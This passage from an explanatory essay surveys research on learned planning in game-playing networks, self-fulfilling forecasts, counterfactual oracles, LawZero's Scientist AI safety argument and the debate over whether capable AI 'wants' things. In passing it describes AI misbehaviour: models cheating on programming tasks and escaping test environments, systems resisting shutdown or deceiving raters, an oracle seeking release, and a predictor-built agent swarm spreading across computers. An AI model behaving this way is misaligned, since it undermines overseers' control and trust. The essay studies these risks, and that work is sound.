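Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether changing the plan changes behaviour over a whole level. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activations to make the long route part of the plan. When the routes were for the player, the network chose the long one 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, it did so 56% to 81% of the time. Random changes of similar size worked only 4% to 34% of the time. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved throughout early training, and found that it began to benefit from thinking time at about the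 point these plans became readable.

The researchers concluded from pictures of the plans forming that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, much as a player can with the card puzzle. But pictures of selected examples are weak evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) made the mechanism much clearer. The network stores its activations in 96 grids, or channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers mark the future paths of the boxes or the player. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

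At the start of a level, the network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its learned weights then extend these marks into paths, one square at a time, from both the boxes and the targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path generally turns only when it can't go straight. At a wall, the network writes negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few squares so another route can form.

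If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps only one was left. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

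To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory at every step, so the network had to recompute their contents from the current board alone. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They found the same main components in four more networks they had trained separately.

Whether this is search depends on how strict the definition is. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, predict a value for each and choose the best. They couldn't find any such values, and the network's thinking time had no clear relation to the number of positions that the A* search algorithm has to examine on the same level. The 2025 account describes a looser process, in which the network creates competing pieces of path, removes those that run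 into obstacles and keeps one. The strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, but shorter paths tend to win because they connect first. The network is still generating candidates and selecting among them at runtime, even if its way of selecting is crude.

The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence supports this only for the goal of getting boxes onto targets within a level. It doesn't suggest that the network aims at anything outside the game.

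### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network runs its layers repeatedly and can run longer on a hard level, whereas Leela's chess network chooses each move in one pass through 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Leela's network nevertheless considers future moves when used without Leela's search program. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it holds about a given square.

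Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. They altered each puzzle slightly, so that Leela's choice changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They then used activation patching on one square at a time.

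The square where the third move would end, h4 in this example, mattered far more than most. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, and a drop of 1.88 lowers that probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, leaving out the first move's target and the altered square, averaged only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

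They also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first through an attention weight, one of about 1.5 million in the network. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela had found a single best line.

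This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move when it chooses the current one. But look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela does this in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before they filtered the set. The effects were weaker in the puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

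*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. A probe could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, only somewhat better than on a network with random weights. The fifth move's importance varied greatly with the pattern of captures, and in some kinds of puzzle it hardly mattered. Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other, which suggests it represents more than one continuation.

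### A few moves or general search?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the networks search in any general sense. Leela may have learned special machinery for each of several common combinations, such as a sacrifice followed by checkmate. That would fit both the differences between Cruz's puzzle types and the fading of the signal by the seventh move. Leela also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't calculate further when a position is harder. For chess, the objection is hard to answer on present evidence.

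Memorised patterns explain Sokoban play less well. A plan that reaches 50 steps ahead is longer than any stock combination, and the network assembles it from small pieces that can join in many ways. The network also copes with problems unlike those it trained on, which a collection of memorised patterns would be unlikely to do. Guez and colleagues trained DRC on levels with four boxes and found that its solve rate fell by only 3.5% with seven. After the 2024 team replaced the part of the network that required a 10×10 board, the network solved levels of up to three or four times the area. In 2025, making the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger was enough for it to solve a 40×40 level.

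These networks still have clear limits. The 2024 network solved simple zigzag corridors up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, however much time it had. Guez and colleagues also compared a larger version of their network with a conventional tree search guided by a small network. On the hardest levels, the tree search solved 94% in 10 hours, while the network alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The network is fast, but unlike a full search program, it doesn't keep finding more solutions for as long as it runs.

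Training a network only to choose good moves can therefore produce planning inside it, though how much seems to depend on the network and the game. Rash moves can lead to failure in Sokoban, so its rewards favour planning, and DRC's grids match the layout of the board, so the network can extend paths square by square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of a different type and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. A language model has no built-in board on which paths could meet, so researchers have to test language models themselves to find out whether they plan.

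## From 2019: optimizing an answer and optimizing the world

A system that searches for an answer can rank the candidates by their content or by the effects of giving them. The search may be equally sophisticated either way, but only a system that ranks answers by their effects has a reason to mislead its reader.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored the problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company builds a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about, and the people around it argue over whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The machine learns only to reduce its errors, but a forecast's error is small if people make it come true by acting on it.

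### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The announcement frightens some of them, so the true probability becomes

p = 0.1 + 0.8q.

If the forecaster says 20%, the real risk is 26%. Only a forecast of 50% turns out to be right, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. Lower is better. The expected score here is

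p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

At q = 0.5 this comes to 0.25, its maximum for q between 0 and 1, so the only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0 or 1 gives 0.1. A run follows an announcement of 0 one time in ten and an announcement of 1 nine times in ten. The forecaster is wrong equally often either way and gets the same score, although announcing 1 will probably ruin the bank.

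A system that ranks announcements by the score they will get after depositors react therefore picks 0 or 1. A system that treats the outcome as fixed uses the frequency of runs after its last forecast as its next forecast. If it starts by announcing 10%, runs occur 18% of the time. It then announces 18%, and runs occur 24.4% of the time. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, where the forecast settles.

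Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general mathematics in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data its own use produces, and performatively optimal if no other rule would score better once the world has reacted. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal. Repeated retraining finds a stable rule only if the world reacts weakly enough. If each extra percentage point in the forecast raised the risk by more than a point, small errors would grow from round to round, and the forecast could drift to an extreme that nobody aimed for.

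Developers can also reward steering without intending to, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They trained learners in a simple game where one move gave more reward immediately and the other improved the next round. The training counted only immediate reward, so the learners should have chosen the first move. But when an outer procedure regularly replaced low-scoring learners with copies of high-scoring ones, learners could learn to choose the move that improved later rounds. The outer procedure compared scores over a longer period, which restored the incentive that the inner training left out.

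### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong had by then proposed a way to remove the incentive. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping human control, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. They then look for a reward that would make even this oracle answer honestly.

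Their "counterfactual oracle" relies on occasional erasure events. With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average this rule gives the highest score when o equals the expected value of F. Since the oracle earns something only when nobody reads its answer, its best policy is to report the value it expects F to have if nobody reads it. An answer that persuades people to release it earns nothing.

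If the risk of a bank run is 10% when nobody hears a forecast, a counterfactual oracle reports 10%. People then read the forecast, and the risk rises to 18%. The oracle's answer is correct for the case where nobody hears it, but its readers want to know the risk they actually face.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap in a small experiment, in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would get a forecast of 6 and then earn 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the public ones, because it never learned from those. (The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5.)

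The gap isn't always a drawback. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that turn out false because someone heeded them. It also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it.

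The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score without anyone having read the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody still has to test the treatment when the answer is erased. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the scoring system.

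Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", which chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe and gets its reward after they have acted on its choice. The list limits what the oracle can say, but it still has an incentive to steer outcomes. If it names a share that will do well, for example, investors may buy the share and prove it right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where naming an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

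### What different kinds of training reward

The bank-run forecast shows how much depends on when and how a system gets its score.

| What the training rewards | Announcement it favours |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in cases where nobody reads the forecast | 10%, if silence leaves the risk at 10% |
| Fit to past outcomes, with repeated retraining | 50% |
| Accuracy after depositors have reacted | 0% or 100% |
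| Approval from readers | Whatever readers find most convincing |

When a model learns from a fixed set of records, its answers can't change those records, so training can only reward the content of the answers. The same is true of the mathematics questions used to train DeepSeek-R1. Although that training was reinforcement learning, it didn't reward effects on the world.

Approval is harder to classify. A rater's approval is an event in the world that the answer causes, but it usually comes quickly and has no direct connection with later events. Approval mostly rewards correct content when the rater can check the answer, as with a short proof, but otherwise it rewards whatever persuades the rater. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that this pressure can produce harmless-seeming flattery and, in more capable systems, deception or resistance to being shut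 down. LawZero is a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded to develop safer AI.

Rewarding a system for outcomes observed after it answers creates the clearest incentive to steer those outcomes. A company can create this incentive indirectly if it trains several forecasters on fixed records, releases them all and keeps the one with the best results. Even with the incentive, a system may never discover how to steer. A system trained only on fixed data could still learn to steer, but without being directly rewarded for it.

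### When the question asks for a plan

Suppose the bank's manager asks how to prevent a run. A system predicts a 4% risk of a run if the bank arranges a deposit guarantee and 7% if it publishes a reassuring statement, so it recommends the guarantee. Although this answer is entirely about consequences in the world, the system's aim can still be confined to the answer, since the guarantee is the better plan even if the manager ignores the advice.

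That changes if the system expects her to reject the guarantee as too expensive and therefore tells her that the risk is 40%. It is then choosing its words to influence what she does. One way to test for this is to keep the effects of each plan fixed and vary how the manager would react to hearing about it. If the recommendation changes, the system is ranking its answers by their effects.

This test fails when the question is about the reader's reaction. A doctor who recommends the diet her patient will stick to, instead of one that would work better if followed, is giving good advice. A system that answers "What should I tell my board so that they agree?" must also predict how people will respond to what they are told. Answering these questions calls for the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky feared from a planning oracle. Advice can also change the facts it rests on. *Fundamental Impossibility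 Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender who learns enough from an AI to sabotage the attacker. The two have then swapped roles, and it is no longer clear whom the AI should help.

Plans are also hard to score without rewarding real outcomes. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't be scored on how well an original plan works, because nobody would try the plan. For choosing among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest having a low-bandwidth oracle pick one from a list, funding both that project and a random one from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick does. The oracle could then gain by picking a project that people will work harder on because an oracle picked it.

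Developers could avoid this by training a system only to predict what would happen if someone took a given action, and using separate code to compare actions. This design is close to the tool Karnofsky sketched in 2011, and it does not resolve Tallinn's worry about what goes on inside the prediction function. LawZero's main project is an attempt to build such a function safely.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

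In their March 2026 position paper, *The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare the predictor they want to build to the laws of physics, which determine where an apple falls without favouring anyone underneath. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, the range of actions available to it, and its goal-directedness, by which they mean preferring some outcomes in its environment to others. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

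The proposal first changes the training data. People write to persuade, entertain or get something done, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate those aims. LawZero would therefore rewrite most text as a record that somebody said something. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become a statement that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though his claim is false. The predictor has to account for why he wrote it, and must consider the possibility that he did so because the claim is true. Developers would reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proven theorems. Users could then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it.

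The system's two main parts are a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. So the design includes search inside the answering system but is meant to keep that search from serving an aim beyond the question.

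Neutrality is supposed to come from "consequence invariance", which means that training never uses information about the effects of the system's predictions. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that the invariance has to cover anticipated effects as well as real ones. Otherwise the system could learn that a slanted forecast would persuade engineers to give it more computers, which would reduce its future errors.

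The predictor still has to account for the fact that forecasts can change what they describe. During training, it would answer the question "What would the probability of a bank run be if you announced q?" for many values of q. For the bank, it should answer 0.1 + 0.8q, and it gains nothing from any particular q. Separate code then looks for a value of q that equals the predicted probability, which here is 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making sure such hypothetical answers are accurate is an open problem.

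Sometimes more than one forecast would come true, for example if depositors stay calm after a low figure and panic after a high one. Choosing between them may decide whether the bank survives. The March paper suggests a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. A longer LawZero paper released that summer instead allows the separate code to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, provided people can audit the rule. This rule is deliberately aimed at an outcome in the world, but it is not part of the predictor.

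### What the 2026 safety argument proves

The longer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out the argument formally. It defines the target of training as the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with a broad set of possible explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they account for a fixed dataset. The ideal predictor just reports these probabilities. A real one will make errors, so the question is whether training could produce a predictor whose errors together make it dangerous.

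A guardrail checks each answer before the user sees it. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log odds of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail still raises the log odds of the harm by more than the designers consider acceptable. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm by a very large amount or on many separate occasions.

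The theorem groups predictors by how far they are from the ideal, as measured by their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any of these groups when the networks still have their random starting values. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases the fraction in any group. At every step of training, the theorem states,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

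For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the fraction in each group is at most C × R, so the average over all groups can't be higher.

The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. To argue that R is small, they imagine a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

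They argue that C should be small because consequence invariance gives training no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors. They define the property formally by swapping possible futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely. An invariant predictor has to treat both versions alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. An invariant predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because by symmetry it would also have to steer towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the property doesn't prevent all steering even in this simple example.

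The paper allows that a network could develop an internal optimizer with its own goal, but argues that this wouldn't change the calculation, because the optimizer would still need a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. And the system has to state the intermediate claims behind its longer arguments, so people might notice a hidden aim in them. But the paper concedes that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, so a hidden optimizer that gives coherent explanations remains possible.

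The argument doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures danger by the ideal predictor's probabilities, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data contain no hint of. It assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result. The paper defers work on groups of interacting predictors, agents built on top of the predictor, and attacks through deceptive questions. It also defers the software that would rewrite the training text, giving only requirements for it.

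### How much the rarity argument can bear

In his talk, Bengio used the game of Go to illustrate how rare goal-directed behaviour is. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to find 100 good ones, random play succeeds with a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Yet AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and became stronger than any human. Training often finds extremely rare networks if something rewards each step towards them. Bengio and colleagues accept this but answer that their training would contain no such reward. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is therefore reassuring only if dangerous behaviour never accompanies something that training does reward.

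It might, because the system has to work out good strategies to predict what a skilled strategist will do, so getting better at prediction makes it better at planning. The Sokoban network shows that training can create planning without anyone asking for it, because planning improves the score. A system can plan without yet having an aim, and nothing in LawZero's scheme would directly reward using that ability on the reader. But nobody has measured C, the quantity that captures this kind of indirect connection.

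The errors may also have a common cause. A predictor with one flaw, such as underestimating harms that build up slowly, could wrongly approve all 10,000 of the chatbot's replies. The figure of one in 10^20,000 would then be meaningless. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not confirm it.

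An organisation may also find consequence invariance hard to maintain. LawZero would let later versions learn from records of what happened after earlier versions were deployed, but would forbid choosing between versions by how well their predictions turned out in deployment. Most developers would want to make that comparison, but doing so would bring back the incentive that Krueger and his co-authors found in their outer procedure.

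Someone at the talk asked Bengio which part was most likely to prove difficult. He pointed to the meaning of the statements the predictor uses to explain its data. For example, "This action is harmless" might gradually come to mean something else inside the network. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare how the predictor and ordinary language models use words.

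Bengio has also qualified the idea that the system isn't an agent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, he said he had focused too much on predictors without goals when people want agents. An honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Asking it about many actions and taking the one that scores best turns the predictor into an agent. Bengio said the same mathematics could show that a version trained for this purpose is safe, but the theorem released that summer covers only the predictor.

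## From 2021: does solving hard problems mean wanting something?

LawZero's case for a safe predictor depends on hidden aims being rare among systems that predict well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) believe nearly the opposite, that a system able to solve hard enough problems will almost inevitably act as though it wants something. Yudkowsky defended this view in 2021 in written conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and Soares gave it a more precise form in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023).

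Soares says an AI "wants" an outcome, in what he calls the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

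### From competence to wanting

The argument has five steps:

1. The hardest problems people want to solve, such as new kinds of large-scale engineering, involve a world too big and surprising for anyone to plan everything in advance.
2. A system can solve such problems reliably only if it keeps finding new ways towards the same target whenever something blocks the old way.
3. A system that does this wants the target, in the behaviourist sense.
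4. Training rewards results, and many different targets can lead to the same good results during training. The system is therefore unlikely to end up with exactly the target its developers intended.
5. To a system that is good at getting round obstacles, people who try to shut it down are one more obstacle.

By this definition, some harmless programs already want things. Soares notes that a chess program that wins however you play is steering the board towards your checkmate. His alarming claim is that training will leave a system with a target nobody chose, and he admits that he supports it with even less argument than the rest. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a liking for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those likings tended to lead to descendants at the time, but the invention of birth control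 weakened that link.

The case for the first step is that a plan covering every possible outcome quickly becomes too large to write. A plan for 20 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible results, would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results, so it is easier to send a biologist than to write the plan. Soares has argued that, for the same reason, no oracle could print out every move you will need before a chess game starts. Asked for a plan in an equally unpredictable situation, an oracle might find nothing or run out of time. Otherwise it could propose running some reasoning system as events unfold, or it could ask for a constant stream of observations and recommend one action at a time. In Soares's view, people would then be relying on an agent, even if they still called it an oracle.

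*The Road to Wanting* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) explains why selection might keep producing this kind of behaviour. Each increase in flexibility lets an animal cope with more obstacles, and even a small one helps it survive. A thermostat holds a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, but it predicts nothing, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F it runs the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre got her to repeat this forty times. In another colony, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A beaver whose twigs keep breaking probably looks for a different sort of twig, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing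 about beavers.

They describe the same change in a driver who stops memorising turns and learns the street map. The game-playing networks partly support this. Training produced planning in the Sokoban network, but the chess transformer played very well without any explicit search. Training seems most likely to produce planning where new problems differ from old ones, which are the problems Soares has in mind.

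Developers are also building agents on purpose. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) point out that customers and investors want them. They also claim that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective, and they cite models that cheated on programming tasks or got out of a test environment. Those models took unrequested steps while working on assigned tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence that they had goals that would outlast those tasks.

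### Designing without persisting

The argument fits a system that acts for months better than one that answers a question. A robot that builds a factory runs into obstacles, whereas a system that only designs the factory stops once it has delivered the drawings. Some critics of Soares think such a system could produce the design in one go, as language models do with many simpler questions. Human engineers would then supply the persistence by building a prototype, noticing what they had left out of the specification and asking again.

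In 2021 Yudkowsky thought this was implausible, or at least not how anyone would first solve such problems, as one commenter on Soares's post understood him. Designing something already involves trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying another, which is a small version of getting round obstacles in the world. Later reasoning models do work on hard problems by trying things and revising them. But the obstacles they meet this way are failed attempts at an answer, and a system can get past those with no aim beyond the answer itself, as a player does in the card puzzle when they give up on 3 × 8 and try 8 ÷ 3.

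### A text predictor asked for paperclips

Veedrac (2022) argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that a system can produce an agent without wanting anything. In the essay's story, you have built a very good text predictor. It has no memory between runs and no preference for the real world over a fictional one, and its training never rewarded it for acquiring resources. You ask it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. When you ask for a better way, it outputs a short computer script.

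The script asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it again for code that would carry out each idea, and runs the code. It is a simple agent whose goal is paperclips. Writing it took no hidden motive. The model only had to recognise that language models can write simple programs, and that a helpful expert would know this and use it. It didn't even know how to call itself, so it made up a plausible command. (The script as printed also misspells the name that holds each idea, so it would have lost every one of them.)

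In the story, you read the script and decide not to run it, and Veedrac imagines what could have happened if you had. The script might have crashed, or placed a few unwanted orders. In the worst case, some of the programs it generated would have started improving the others, spread to every computer they could reach and shut down less organised rivals. The model would have stayed the same, while the intelligence grew around it in a structure of programs prompting programs.

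In Armstrong's scenario, a tool AI ranks every possible plan and finds that the best one puts the tool in charge. Veedrac's story reaches a similar outcome with only a predictor that gives good answers, because building an agent is sometimes a good answer. The step from one script to a self-improving swarm is much less certain, since it requires long chains of generated code to work without anyone stopping them. But the first part of the story needs little more than a user who runs code without reading it. That part also doesn't support the claim that training gives a model a goal of its own, because the user asked for paperclips and could presumably have got a script for something else by asking for it.

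### Where the target comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares along these lines. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" If it is then asked about Y, is it still pursuing the same goal, or just using its skill at predicting the effects of actions? Language models already suggest ways round obstacles when asked, and if a program carries out the suggestions, the combination often succeeds. By Soares's definition, the combination wants to succeed. But whoever writes the question can change what it wants by writing a different question, and can test the result. The usual arguments for AI risk depend on a system whose wants people can't control or test.

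The two sides therefore disagree about whether each question supplies the target or the same target persists across questions. Write q for the question and a for an answer. A system of Christiano's kind picks the answer with the highest

V(a, q),

which measures how well a answers q. The system that Soares fears picks the answer with the highest

W(a),

which measures how far giving that answer advances a target that is the same for every q.

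Suppose a city asks how to attract more tourists, and a year later asks how to get rid of them. A system that maximises V will produce a second plan that undoes the first. A system that maximises W, the amount of computing power under its control, may include a large data centre for monitoring visitors in both plans. But this difference may not be visible, because while the second system depends on its users' goodwill, the answer that most increases W may be the best answer to the question.

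Soares's defenders replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that a language model inside a program that keeps asking it for the next step does want what the prompt tells it to want. They treated whether people can see and control those wants as a separate question. Their reply is a fair reading of the post's title, but it gives up most of what made the argument worrying. Christiano objected that the definition of wanting changes halfway through the argument. At first, any system that completes a long task counts as wanting to complete it, but the later steps depend on the assumption that any system that wants something will undermine its users' safety measures.

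He also thought the evidence was going against Soares, because AI systems were completing longer and longer tasks without showing the troubling kind of wants. He asked for an example of a task that no AI would manage before it had them. One of Soares's defenders relayed Soares's earlier proposal to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines ought to do, and see whether it came up with the indirect approaches that researchers later invented. That would be a good test of original thinking, but it isn't clear why a model that passed would have to want anything.

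Ngo made a related distinction in 2021. He argued that a system could be excellent at planning, and could even work out how someone might achieve a very large-scale goal, without having that goal itself. Yudkowsky doubted that this would make the system safe, since a plan powerful enough to change the world is dangerous whoever carries it out. As in the tool AI debate, his objection concerns the danger of the answer, not the aims of the system.

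### How training could fix a target

Long tasks don't have to produce long-term wants, because a user can ask for the best next action each time something changes. Training can also be done in steps. Developers who want an AI that can run a six-month project could reward it for the final result, or have a person rate each hour of its work by how promising it looks. At 40 hours a week, hourly ratings give about 1,040 training signals in the time that rewarding the result gives one. An AI trained on hourly ratings has reason to do work that a rater will think promising, but it needn't care how the project turns out. It might run the project less well as a result, and nobody in the exchange could say how much less.

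People on both sides of the exchange accepted that heavy use of reinforcement learning would weaken this defence. Developers have since used it heavily, although much of that training resembles DeepSeek-R1's, where the correct answer changes with every question while the grading stays the same. Christiano thought that a system that earns high reward across many situations is especially likely to want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, and that competence of any kind makes this more likely. If training on questions does produce a fixed target, the most plausible one is a high grade. The models that cheated on programming tasks behaved as they would if they had this target, but a habit of taking shortcuts would look the same.

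A later reviewer of Soares's post listed three ways to avoid disaster even if competence and wanting go together. A system might also want to act with integrity, and want that more than its other goals. Its developers might shape its wants so that they don't lead it to betray people in new situations. Or people might stay involved at each step, for example by using oracles, instead of building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer thought the link between long tasks and wanting was obvious, but voted against including the post among the best of its year, partly because it discusses none of these options.

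### Scoring behaviour against a goal

If wanting comes in degrees, researchers should be able to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do so. According to the summary in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that you can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese.

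Suppose the mouse is at a junction with n ways to go. Let U(a) be how much cheese it can expect after taking direction a. The hypothesis that it wants cheese says that it takes direction a with a probability p(a) proportional to

exp(β × U(a)).

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it takes the best direction. This formula gives the most random behaviour possible for any given average amount of cheese, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the method is therefore called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score is the average of

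log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)

over the directions the mouse actually takes, using the value of β that makes this average highest. It measures how much better the cheese hypothesis predicts the mouse than blind guessing does.

At a junction with two directions, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1, and a mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53.

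On this measure, a mouse that badly wants the cheese but can't work out the maze scores little better than one that doesn't care about the cheese. Tom Everitt, who helped develop the measure, tried to fix this problem in his next one.

### Whether a model uses what it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their formula is

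GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is how well the model does on average, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and picking the two tallest gives 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm but actually averages 16.8 cm. It has gained 1.8 cm over random picking out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 0.75.

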